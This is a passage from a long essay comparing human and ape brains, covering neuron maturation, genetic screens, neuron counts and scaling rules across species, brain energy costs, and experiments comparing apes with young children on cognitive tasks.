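Human neurons take unusually long to mature. According to *Exploring the singularity of human neurons*, a 2025 review, synapse formation takes about five to ten years in humans, but months in macaques and weeks in mice. Other parts of maturation continue into a person's twenties.

Some of this delay is built into the cells. *Comparison of induced neurons reveals slower structural and functional maturation in humans* describes neurons grown from human and ape cells in a dish, outside a developing brain. The human and ape neurons took shape and acquired their basic electrical properties on much the same schedule, but the human neurons were later to switch on the genes for synapses, to fire, and to signal to each other.

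A long period of building connections could leave more time for experience to shape them, and many neuroscientists think this underlies the human capacity for learning. Most of the evidence comes from comparing species that also differ in many other ways. The most direct evidence is that *SRGAP2C* slows the maturation of spines and improves learning in mice, but the gene also adds connections, and either effect could explain the improvement. If slow maturation does matter, part of the advantage of a human brain comes from years of learning, which a comparison of brain sizes would miss.

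### A few large changes or many small ones

The genes above are a biased sample, because researchers are most likely to notice changes with large effects. Screens that test hundreds or thousands of candidates at once are less biased. Song and colleagues describe a screen that deleted 409 human accelerated regions, one at a time, and found that 15 affected the growth of neural stem cells. Another screen, in chimpanzee cells, silenced 6,358 stretches of DNA that humans have lost and found that 20 were working enhancers.

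These low hit rates may understate how many regions have a function, because the screens mostly measured cell growth, in one or two cell types, and many genes have several enhancers that can compensate for each other. Other tests detect other effects: *So Fragile, So Human* (2026) reports that one change in an accelerated region increased the outgrowth of branches from human neurons.

By a rough calculation, twelve mutations would triple the brain's size if each made it 10 percent larger and the effects multiplied (1.1^12 ≈ 3.1). At 1 percent each, it would take about 110. Both numbers are tiny compared with the 1.5 million letter changes on the human line that could have mattered. The geneticist Craig Lowe favours many mutations rather than a few. Lab Manager's *Human Evolution Wasn’t Just the Sheet Music, but How It Was Played* quotes him as saying that "there wasn’t really one mutation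 that gave you a large brain". Song and colleagues treat the question as open.

A small local change can also have wide effects. In *Human-chimpanzee tetraploid system defines mechanisms of species-specific neural gene regulation*, Song, Carter and colleagues (2025) fused human and chimpanzee cells so that both genomes shared one cell. If the two species' versions of a gene still behaved differently, the difference had to come from DNA near that gene. One such gene, *POU3F2*, influenced many synapse genes and how often neurons fired. Brain evolution may have involved a modest number of changes at control points like this one, along with many weaker changes, but current screens cannot show how much each group contributed.

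Whether these changes to brain tissue affect thought is much less certain. No experiment has shown that a human-specific DNA change improves reasoning, planning or language in an ape or a monkey. The closest evidence is a 2019 study by Shi and colleagues, in which a handful of rhesus monkeys with the human version of *MCPH1*, a gene for brain growth, did better than other monkeys on a test of short-term memory. Nobody has put any of these changes into a living chimpanzee, and an organoid has no behaviour to test.

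In people, most of the evidence comes from damaging mutations. Song and colleagues report that rare mutations in human accelerated regions contribute to autism, more consistently than mutations in other conserved brain enhancers. These regions therefore matter for human social and mental development. But disrupting one does not restore the chimpanzee version, so these mutations cannot show how much the human version added.

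## Brain size and neuron counts across species

An adult human brain is about three and a half times as large as a chimpanzee's. Popular accounts often say four times, which is too high. Typical averages are 1,350 cubic centimetres for humans and 390 for chimpanzees. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) uses masses of 1,460 and 449 grams, a ratio of 3.25. Brain tissue is only slightly denser than water, so grams and cubic centimetres are nearly interchangeable.

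The gap in cortical neurons is smaller. The usual human figure is 16.3 billion, and the best chimpanzee count is 7.4 billion, so humans have a little over twice as many.

| Species | Brain mass | Neurons, whole brain | Neurons, cortex | Basis of the cortex figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 g | 86 billion | 16.3 billion | Counted in four men |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | About 30 billion (estimate) | 7.4 billion | Counted in one hemisphere and doubled |
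| Gorilla | 574 g | About 30 billion (estimate) | About 9 billion | Estimated from the pattern in other primates |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | Counted in one animal |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 57 billion | 3.2 billion | Counted in one hemisphere and doubled |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3,608 g | No figure | 37.2 billion (disputed) | Estimated from slices of ten brains |
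| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion | Counted |
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion | Counted |

Birds have no layered cortex like a mammal's, so their figures are for the pallium, the equivalent part of the bird brain.

The neuron figures for apes rest on little direct evidence. In *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere*, Collins, Turner and colleagues (2016) found 3.7 billion neurons in 742 pieces of cortex from a single animal. For gorillas, Herculano-Houzel and Kaas (2011), in *Gorilla and Orangutan Brains Conform to the Primate Cellular Scaling Rules*, counted only the neurons in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. They calculated the rest from the pattern in other primates. The brain sizes they predicted this way matched the real ones, but nobody has counted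 the neurons in a gorilla's cortex.

### Counting neurons in a dissolved brain

Anatomists used to estimate the number of neurons in a brain by counting them in thin slices under a microscope and scaling up. This is slow, and it can be inaccurate because neurons are much denser in some places than in others. In the early 2000s the Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel looked for a way to remove the unevenness. Every neuron has a single nucleus, the compartment that holds its DNA. SAPIENS's *How Human Smarts Evolved* describes how she learned to dissolve brain tissue while keeping the nuclei intact.

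The researcher hardens the tissue in formaldehyde, cuts it into blocks and grinds each block in detergent until it becomes an even liquid. A dye that binds to DNA makes the nuclei glow blue, and the researcher counts them in a tiny sample of known volume. Suppose a block makes 100 millilitres of liquid, and a sample of one ten-thousandth of a millilitre contains 150 nuclei. The liquid would fill a million such samples, so the block had 150 million cells. A second stain, which sticks to a protein called NeuN, marks the nuclei that came from neurons. If it marks 40 in every 100, the block had 60 million neurons.

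Mixing corrects for uneven density, but it destroys all information about where each neuron was. The method also misses some types of neuron, because the second stain detects the NeuN protein and not all neurons carry it.

The well-known figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains by Azevedo and colleagues. The four counts averaged 86.1 billion, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculated how precisely this sample estimates the average for men. The 95 percent margin of error is 3.18 × 8.1 / √4, or about 13 billion, so the true average could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. The only other study he found used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion.

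The women's brains were lighter, and adjusting for that would raise their average to about 79 billion neurons. But the adjustment assumes that heavier brains have more neurons, and in these five women they did not. The lightest brain, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion neurons, and the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had 63 billion. Age or small differences in laboratory procedure might also matter. Goriely concludes that nobody knows the average.

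Estimates for the cortex are no more certain. According to the 2024 review *The uniqueness of the human brain*, three studies put the average number of human cortical neurons at 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, which is between 1.4 and 2.8 times as many as in the one chimpanzee in the comparison. The studies used different methods, so this range may exaggerate the uncertainty, but the evidence supports nothing more precise than "about twice as many".

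### Primate and rodent brains

Herculano-Houzel is best known for finding that the number of neurons rises faster with brain size in primates than in rodents. A capybara's brain is 190 times as heavy as a mouse's but has only 22 times as many neurons, because neurons take up more room in larger rodent brains. A human brain is about 190 times as heavy as a marmoset's and has 134 times as many neurons.

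Biologists describe the relationship between brain mass and neuron number as a power law, in which mass is proportional to neuron number raised to some exponent. An exponent of 1 would mean that mass and neuron number grow at the same rate. *Cellular scaling rules for primate brains* (Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues, 2007) reported a nearly proportional relationship across primates, and Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, using more species, give an exponent of 1.13. For rodents the exponent is about 1.6. Doubling the mass of a primate brain therefore adds about 85 percent to its neuron count (2^(1/1.13) ≈ 1.85), while doubling the mass of a rodent brain adds about 54 percent (2^(1/1.6) ≈ 1.54).

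The difference becomes very large at the human number of neurons. A rat's brain weighs about 1.8 grams and has 200 million neurons. A rodent with 86 billion neurons would have 430 times as many, so its brain would weigh 430^1.6, or about 16,000, times as much as the rat's, or 29 kilograms. SAPIENS gives 35 kilograms. An exponent of 1.63 instead of 1.6 would account for the gap, because small changes in the exponent have a large effect when the rule is extended to a brain hundreds of times heavier than any rodent's.

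Wiring may explain much of the contrast. Neurons in larger brains have to send signals further, and in rodents the fibres that carry those signals become longer and thicker. An agouti, a large rodent, has eight times as many cortical neurons as a mouse but 77 times as much white matter, the tissue made up of these fibres. A capuchin monkey has eight times as many cortical neurons as a galago, a small primate, but only 11 times as much white matter. Jon Kaas, who worked with Herculano-Houzel on the primate counts, thinks that primates kept most neurons small by leaving long-distance communication to about 1 percent of them. The rest connect mainly to their neighbours, which would also favour many specialized areas. Humans have about 360 cortical areas, compared with about 40 in rodents of any size.

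The anthropologist Robert Barton accepted that primates pack their neurons more densely than other mammals. He was not yet convinced that they also gain neurons at a faster rate as their brains grow, because Herculano-Houzel had counted neurons in only about a dozen of the several hundred primate species. Density alone still gives primates many more neurons for their brain size. A giraffe's brain is heavier than a gorilla's, but its cortex has 1.7 billion neurons, about a fifth of the estimate for a gorilla's.

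Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with as many neurons as one would expect in any primate brain of its size. On this view, the great apes are the exception, because their bodies are unusually large for their brains. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, a later paper from the same line of research, adds that the balance of neurons between the cortex and the rest of the human brain is also normal for a primate.

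The human cortex fits the primate pattern less closely than these statements suggest. The primate formula that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons for a brain of human mass, and the usual human count is a third lower. This gap doesn't support the view that humans have an exceptionally dense cortex, because the count is below the prediction.

### Evidence for more than scaling

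A scaled-up brain could still have different proportions. Much of the argument is about association cortex, the areas that combine information from the senses, memory and plans instead of handling raw sensation or movement. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* describes a study that stretched a map of the chimpanzee brain to fit a human one. The map needed the most stretching in association areas of the prefrontal cortex and the side of the temporal lobe.

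Estimates of the prefrontal share of the cortex differ. Korbinian Brodmann, who mapped the cortex in the early twentieth century, put it at nearly 30 percent in humans and 17 percent in chimpanzees. In *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2016) found that about 8 percent of cortical neurons were prefrontal in both humans and other primates. Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018) measured tissue in brain scans and found that the prefrontal share of grey matter, which contains the neurons' cell bodies, was up to 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, while the prefrontal share of white matter was 1.7 times as large.

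The studies disagree partly because they define and measure the prefrontal cortex differently. Gabi's team counted neurons in the cortex in front of the corpus callosum, the bridge between the two hemispheres, which leaves out some areas that other anatomists call prefrontal. Donahue's team measured volume, and a region can take up more space without having more neurons if its neurons have longer branches. Even if the prefrontal share of cortical neurons were the same in both species, humans would have many more prefrontal neurons, about 1.3 billion (8 percent of 16.3 billion) compared with about 600 million in chimpanzees.

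The white-matter result fits other evidence that long-range connections changed. Rilling and colleagues reported in 2008 that the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres linking frontal and temporal areas that humans use for language, reaches much further into the temporal lobe in humans than in chimpanzees.

Individual neurons also differ between humans and chimpanzees. *Dendritic morphology of pyramidal neurons in the chimpanzee neocortex* compared the shapes of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, in four areas. Human neurons had longer and more branched dendrites, the fibres that receive signals, in all four. The prefrontal neurons were the most complex in both species.

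Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues reported in 2021 that large pyramidal neurons from nine nonhuman mammal species followed a common rule relating cell size to the number of ion channels, the pores that carry electrical current. Human neurons had far fewer channels than the rule predicts. Fewer channels would save energy and might change how a neuron combines its inputs. But the nine species included two monkeys and no apes, so the change could have happened before humans and chimpanzees split.

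Most of the measurable reorganization of the human brain is modest compared with its threefold growth. It could still have mattered a great deal, because a new long-range connection might let existing areas work together in a way that extra neurons would not. If design and size changed together, we cannot tell from the human case how much either would have achieved alone. Yudkowsky and Soares's phrase about a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware fits the anatomy well, but it leaves open whether the larger size or the upgrade contributed more to human intelligence.

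### Elephants, whales and birds

Herculano-Houzel thinks the number of cortical neurons is the main limit on what a brain can do, and that humans have the most. She originally proposed that the limit was the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum, but data from elephants made that version untenable. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human figure, but 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum. The elephant's cortex weighs more than twice as much as a human's but has a third as many neurons. Herculano-Houzel then limited the hypothesis to the cortex. The cortex is a sensible place to look for flexible thought, but she made the change after seeing the elephant data, so the narrower hypothesis needed a separate test.

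Pilot whales seemed to refute the idea that neuron number explains human abilities. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) counted neurons in slices from ten long-finned pilot whales, which are large dolphins. They estimated an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the cortex, about twice the human number, and concluded that the idea was wrong.

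Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think such estimates are far too high. They dissolved half the brain of a minke whale and estimated that the whole brain had 3.2 billion cortical neurons, compared with 12.8 billion in an earlier study of slices. They predict about 3 billion for a related pilot whale, based on the pattern in hoofed mammals, the closest living relatives of whales. They attribute the earlier, higher estimate to the slice method, because that study examined only 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain.

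The two minke figures differ by a factor of four, which is too large a gap for a small sample alone to explain, because chance error in a count of 200 neurons is only about 7 percent. Uneven density does not obviously explain the gap either. The earlier figure implies about 11,300 neurons per milligram of grey matter, while the densest block that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found had 4,510, so the earlier study's slices would have had to over-represent the densest layers of the cortex. The newer figure could instead be too low, if the NeuN stain missed many whale neurons. As a check, the team showed that its count of other cells, 133 billion, roughly agreed with the older study's. But 9.6 billion unstained neurons would make up only 7 percent of that total, too few for the check to detect.

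The lower figure is still more likely to be right. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* (2014), from Herculano-Houzel's group, predicted that whales would follow the pattern of hoofed mammals, and the minke whale did. Dissolving and slicing have also given similar results when researchers carefully used both on the same tissue. Using both methods on one pilot whale brain would test the figure directly.

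Evidence from birds partly supports neuron number as an explanation for differences in intelligence. A 2016 study by Olkowicz and colleagues, summarized in *Bird brains* and the source of the raven and macaw figures above, found that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size. A macaw has slightly more neurons in its pallium than a rhesus monkey has in its cortex (1.9 billion against 1.7 billion), although the monkey's brain is more than four times as heavy. The higher density of neurons in bird brains helps explain why a Eurasian jay, with a brain smaller than a walnut, did better on a test of impulse control than some primates with brains five times as large.

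But *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens performed much like great apes on a broad set of tasks, though a raven has about a sixth as many of these neurons as a chimpanzee. Either the tasks don't test abilities that apes have and ravens lack, or each raven neuron contributes more. Raven neurons are small and close together, so signals travel shorter distances. If neurons differ that much in what they contribute, neuron counts are only a rough guide to ability, and humans could have gained from better neurons or wiring as well as from more neurons.

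### Brain size and test scores among people

People with larger brains do slightly better on intelligence tests. Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, which means that brain volume is associated with about 6 percent of the variation in scores. Men's brains are about a tenth larger than women's on average, but men and women have about the same average IQ.

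The correlation between brain volume and IQ among humans can explain little of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Adult brain volume has a standard deviation of about 120 cubic centimetres, and IQ has one of 15 points. With a correlation of 0.24, an extra 120 cubic centimetres goes with 0.24 × 15, or 3.6, more points. A chimpanzee's brain is about 960 cubic centimetres smaller than a human's, or eight standard deviations, so this rough calculation predicts a score only 29 points below the human average. Many people with IQs around 70 read and hold jobs, and almost all of them talk, but no chimpanzee does any of these things.

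One possible reason for the mismatch is that brain size is a poor predictor of neuron number within a species. Goriely found no clear link in the five women's brains, and Mortensen and colleagues found no significant one among their ten whales, though both samples are tiny. If the link is weak, a person with a large brain may have bigger or more widely spaced neurons rather than more of them, whereas humans do have more neurons than chimpanzees.

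The other possible reason is that brain size was never the main cause of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. People of all brain sizes share a wiring plan and a period of childhood learning that chimpanzees lack. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet, that people vary too little to show what a different design could do, applies here too. The weak correlation therefore does not show that returns to a better brain are small, but it does count against the view that ability rises steeply with brain size when everything else stays the same.

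### The energy cost of neurons

Neurons use a lot of energy. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* used published measurements from rodents and primates, including humans, and found that a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a brain uses about six kilocalories a day for every billion neurons. At that rate, a human brain with 86 billion neurons would use about 516 kilocalories a day, and a chimpanzee brain with 30 billion about 180. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but accounts for 20 to 25 percent of a resting adult's energy use.

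The energy a larger brain needs may explain why other apes did not evolve one. Gorillas spend at least eight hours a day finding and eating food, and Herculano-Houzel calculates that a gorilla with a human-sized brain would need another hour and a half (Neuroscience News, *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*). Humans on the raw diet of other primates would have to eat for nine and a half hours a day.

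Herculano-Houzel and the primatologist Richard Wrangham think cooking removed this limit. Heat softens food and breaks down starch and protein before they reach the gut, so people spend less time chewing and absorb more energy from each meal. The timing is a difficulty for this idea because hominin brains began to grow markedly about two million years ago, while the earliest widely accepted traces of fire inside a cave are about one million years old. Hearths become common in the archaeological record only about 400,000 years ago. Early fires may have left few traces, but cooking may also have come too late to start the growth.

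Other changes could have met the energy needs of the first increase in brain size. Zink and Lieberman found in 2016 that early humans who got a third of their diet from meat, and used stone tools to slice the meat and pound their roots, would have chewed about a sixth less than if they had eaten only unprocessed roots, even without fire. Most of that reduction came from eating meat. Humans also have a faster metabolism than other apes. Pontzer and colleagues reported in the same year that people use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos of the same body size, which is more than the extra energy the human brain uses.

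## How apes and humans compare on the same mental tests

Educated adults rely heavily on language, schooling and other people's inventions, so their abilities are a poor guide to what a human brain can do by itself. Psychologists who compare apes with humans therefore often test toddlers. This reduces the effect of culture but does not remove it, because toddlers have been learning from other people since birth.

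### The same tasks for apes and toddlers

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo and were ten years old on average. The orangutans lived in a care centre in Indonesia and were six on average. Each participant spent three to five hours over several days with one human experimenter. In most tasks the experimenter hid a reward behind a window, and the participant put a finger through a hole to choose a hiding place.

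Herrmann and colleagues expected children to beat apes mainly in the skills for learning from other people, and to use those skills later to acquire other mental skills. If humans simply have more of every mental ability, children should instead lead by a similar margin on every kind of task. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
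| **Physical tasks, average** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space (keeping track of a hidden reward) | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities (telling more from less) | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality (using tools, inferring where food is from a noise or shape) | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social tasks, average** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning (copying a solution) | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication (using and giving cues such as pointing) | 72 | 57 | 55 |
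| Theory of mind (following a gaze, grasping an intention) | 65 | 40 | 36 |

A few trials strongly influence the averages that seem to show a clean split between physical and social thinking. Leaving out social learning, a single task of three trials, cuts the children's lead over chimpanzees on social tasks from 38 points to 20. Among the physical tasks, children did better than chimpanzees on three of the four that tested causality. Chimpanzees caught up on the causality average because 74 percent of them, but only 23 percent of the children, raked in a reward with a stick in a task with one trial. Without that task, the causality averages are 80 percent for children and 63 percent for chimpanzees.

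Guessing also shrinks the gaps on physical tasks, because most of them can be solved by luck. Children scored 85 percent and chimpanzees 61 percent on finding food from the noise it made. If there were two hiding places to choose from, children would score 85 by knowing the answer on 70 percent of trials and guessing on the rest, and chimpanzees would score 61 by knowing it on 22 percent. The gap without guessing would then be 48 points instead of 24. Most of the social tasks gave no credit for guessing, so the raw scores exaggerate how much larger the gap is on social tasks than on physical ones.

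To explain the causality results, Herrmann and colleagues also suggested that humans may be better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

The tie on physical tasks also depends on the children's age. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) quotes the journal Science as saying that the researchers picked an age at which children's physical skills are about the same as chimpanzees'. So the tie does not show that the two species are equally good at physical problems. The children's large lead on social tasks is more informative, because at that age they only matched ten-year-old chimpanzees on physical tasks.

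The same battery may be too coarse to detect differences between animals. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons scored much like apes. Ravens have also scored much like apes. Yet a chimpanzee has more than four times as many cortical neurons as a rhesus macaque. Either the extra neurons contribute little to these tasks, or the tasks don't measure the abilities those neurons support.

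### Ayumu's memory for numbers

A chimpanzee named Ayumu became famous for beating university students at a memory task. For *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Inoue and Matsuzawa taught three chimpanzee mothers and their young to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the memory test, five numerals appeared in random places and soon turned into white squares, which the player had to touch in the order of the numerals they had replaced. A guesser would succeed on average once in 120 tries (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120).

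When the numerals stayed on the screen for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and the nine students both got about 80 percent right, according to Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*. At 210 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to move around the screen, the students fell to about 40 percent, but Ayumu stayed near 80 percent.

However, Ayumu had practised for many sessions and the students had not. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy. Inoue and Matsuzawa had also compared the best of their young chimpanzees with the average student. Ayumu's mother Ai, the best of the older animals, did worse than the students.

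The primatologist Frans de Waal, in *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?*, an extract from his 2016 book, objects that Ayumu can recall nine numerals with 80 percent accuracy and that no human had managed this. Even if practice would also close that gap, the result counts against the view that a bigger brain improves every ability, because a chimpanzee with a brain less than a third the size of a human's does about as well on this task as a practised human.

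### Competitive games

Chimpanzees have also done well in simple strategy games. In one, two players each choose left or right without seeing the other's choice. The matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. An opponent can exploit a predictable player, so both should mix their choices at particular rates. Game theorists call this pair of rates an equilibrium, because neither player can do better by changing their own rate alone.

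Suppose the matcher earns three pieces of apple for matching on the left and one for matching on the right, while the mismatcher earns two for any mismatch. If the mismatcher chooses left with probability q, the matcher earns 3q on average by choosing left and 1 − q by choosing right. These are equal when q is one quarter, so the mismatcher should choose left a quarter of the time. A similar calculation shows that the matcher should choose left half the time. Oddly, the matcher's unequal rewards require the mismatcher, not the matcher, to depart from an even split. People often get this wrong and favour the side that gives them the larger reward.

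Christopher Martin, Colin Camerer, Tetsuro Matsuzawa and colleagues reported in 2014 that chimpanzees in Kyoto made choices at rates very close to the equilibrium predicted by game theory, and adjusted when the rewards changed. Two groups of people, one in Japan and one in Guinea, were further from equilibrium. Kannan (2014), in *Chimpanzees Outplay Humans in Brain Games*, took this as a hint that chimpanzees may have better memory and strategic ability than humans.

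That reading goes too far, because a player can approach equilibrium by favouring whatever has worked lately, without thinking about what the opponent is planning. Equilibrium play is also not always the best strategy, since a player who spots a bias in the opponent can do better by exploiting it. The experiment does show that chimpanzees track an opponent's habits well in a fast, repetitive contest, which may resemble the competition they face in their own groups.

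### Reasoning about what cannot be seen

A player can learn the numeral task and the matching game by watching what happens on the screen. In *Of apes & men* (2004), the American psychologist Daniel Povinelli proposes that humans and chimpanzees form many of the same concepts about observable things, but that only humans form concepts of unobservable things, such as beliefs, forces and the number zero.

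Povinelli's evidence comes from pairs of situations that look similar but differ in something unseen. In one experiment, chimpanzees could beg for food from a caretaker with a blindfold over her eyes or from one with a blindfold over her mouth. Two-year-old children asked the person who could see them, but the chimpanzees preferred her only after many trials. In another, chimpanzees learned to pull in a platform by hooking a ring. When Povinelli offered them a choice of tools, they acted as if a tool that merely touched an object could pull it. The chimpanzee Ai still mixed up 0 and 1 after thousands of trials.

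Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, widened this into a claim about relations between relations. A preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although the two animals look nothing alike and neither do their homes. Penn and colleagues think no other animal can do this, and that this is why other species lack language, mathematics and theories about hidden causes. They describe the difference as one of degree, in how closely a brain approximates a system that manipulates symbols by rules, but with very large effects.

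Apes seem to pass a simple version of the test. An animal that sees two identical objects, AA, must choose BB over CD, and one that sees EF must choose GH over JJ. Chimpanzees, three orangutans and a gorilla have passed, and the orangutans and gorilla had no training in symbols. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass by judging how varied each display looks, without any idea of "same" or "different".

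Baboons may match displays by how varied the icons are rather than by judging whether they are the same or different. In one experiment, baboons and people learned to match displays of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. When the sample was cut to two icons, people did almost as well as before, but the baboons fell to chance whenever the two icons differed. Entropy, one measure of variety, is zero for identical icons, four bits for 16 different ones (log₂ 16) and one bit for two different ones. The result fits a reliance on variety, since one bit would be harder to tell from zero than four bits. The experiment did not include apes, which may pass such tests in another way.

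Other psychologists doubt that a single missing ability explains so much. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals might reason better about relations if they had the early experiences that prepare children for it. In another reply to the same paper, Suddendorf (2008) attributes the apparent break between human and animal minds to the extinction of every species in between.

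Later experiments have also weakened the claim that chimpanzees have no idea of what others see or believe. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which chimpanzees watched someone who held a false belief about where an object was. The chimpanzees looked in advance towards the place where that person would wrongly search. Povinelli could answer that the chimpanzees had learned a rule about behaviour, such as "people search where an object was last in front of them".

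Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tested that answer in 2019. They let some apes discover that a screen was opaque and others that a similar-looking screen was see-through up close. Both groups then watched a person go behind the screen while someone moved an object. Only the apes that had found the screen opaque expected the person to search in the old place. Both groups saw the same events, so a rule about visible behaviour does not easily explain the difference. The apes seem to have used their own experience with the screen to predict what the person could see.

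### Changing a belief when the evidence changes

Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, tested whether chimpanzees weigh evidence. They worked at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda, where Herrmann and colleagues had tested some of the chimpanzees in their own study. An experimenter hid food in one of two boxes and gave the chimpanzee a clue that favoured one box. The chimpanzee chose a box, then received a clue that favoured the other box and could choose again.

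Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) describes the procedure. In the first experiment, the weak clue was a rattling sound and the strong one was a view into the box through glass. In the second, the weak clue was a trace of food behind the box and the strong one was a rattling sound. In both, the chimpanzees were more likely to switch when the stronger clue came second. A habit of following the latest clue cannot explain this, because the order varied. A preference for sight over sound cannot explain it either, because a sound was the weak clue in one experiment and the strong clue in the other. Across all five experiments, the chimpanzees made the rational choice two to three times as often as the alternative, according to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds*.

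In the hardest experiment in *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), 22 chimpanzees first chose a box because they had seen food through blurry glass or heard something rattle inside. The experimenter then undermined this clue without contradicting it, by showing them that the "food" was a picture of an apple stuck to a screen or that the rattle came from a stone. In comparison trials, the experimenter revealed something that left the clue intact, such as a clear screen or a leaf. The chimpanzees switched boxes more often when the clue had been undermined, even though nothing new pointed to the other box.

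Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that he thinks this is hard to explain unless chimpanzees reflect on their reasons. But a chimpanzee that learns a stone made the noise could simply lower its estimate that the box contains food, without thinking about why it held the earlier belief. Either way, the animal uses an explanation for a sound to revise its belief about something hidden, so it does more than follow habits based on what it can see. This does not require an analogy between two unlike relations, so it does not contradict Penn and colleagues' narrower claim. Hanna Schleihauf, another of the researchers, suggests that people go further because they give each other reasons and ask for them.

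### Captive apes and children raised by people

A problem with most of these comparisons is that humans designed and gave the tests, so children were tested by their own species and apes by another. A parent sat with each child in Herrmann's study, and most sanctuary chimpanzees are orphans who lost their mothers to hunters. The children had also spent their lives among adults who point, demonstrate and explain.

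Herrmann and colleagues partly answer this objection. They say that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no sign that apes did better with another ape as a partner. In their own study, the apes were bolder than the children with new people and objects, and boldness did not predict social scores, so fear of the tester is an unlikely explanation. Upbringing could still matter, because an ape can be at ease with a person and still have little practice at reading human gestures.

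In 2011, Jamie Russell, Heidi Lyn and colleagues gave a similar set of tasks to apes raised in ordinary captive conditions and to a few apes whose human carers had communicated with them constantly since infancy. The second group did better, especially on communication, and scored close to Herrmann's two-year-olds. In 1993, Michael Tomasello and colleagues had found that human-reared apes copied actions on objects about as well as toddlers did, while apes raised by their mothers did much worse.

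Upbringing therefore explains part of the social gap at age two, though so few apes have been raised by people that nobody can say how much. Some of the human-reared apes' advantage may also come from years of practice at games with people. Human-reared apes have still levelled off. In the 1930s Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their son Donald for nine months. At first Gua responded to more spoken phrases than Donald did, but he had overtaken her by the end, and she never spoke.

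### What shows at age two and what comes later

In 2014, Victoria Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues followed up the 2007 comparison by testing children, chimpanzees and bonobos between two and four years old. At two, the children matched the apes on physical tasks and did better on social ones. By four, they did better on both, while the apes' physical scores had barely changed. The children's lead in physical reasoning thus appears before they start school, but after two more years of conversation and instruction.

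These results fit poorly with the idea that ability rises steeply with brain size alone. A child's brain reaches roughly 80 percent of its adult size by the second birthday, or about 1,080 cubic centimetres, which is 2.8 times the size of an adult chimpanzee's. Yet at two and a half, children do no better than chimpanzees on physical problems. Many of their neural connections are still immature, so the extra tissue may improve performance later. If so, the improvement depends on years of growth and learning as well as on size.

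Researchers disagree about how much of the later growth comes from other people. Penn and colleagues quote Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy's guess that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have mental skills not very different from an ape's, but they think language and culture cannot fully explain the human advantage. Raising a child alone to find out would be unethical, but the human-reared apes partly test the reverse case. They had human company and instruction from infancy, and still did not go on to reason or speak as older children do. The individual human brain therefore matters, but at age two its clearest advantage is in learning from others, which helps a child most when there are people to learn from.

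## Whether primate species differ along one general intelligence factor

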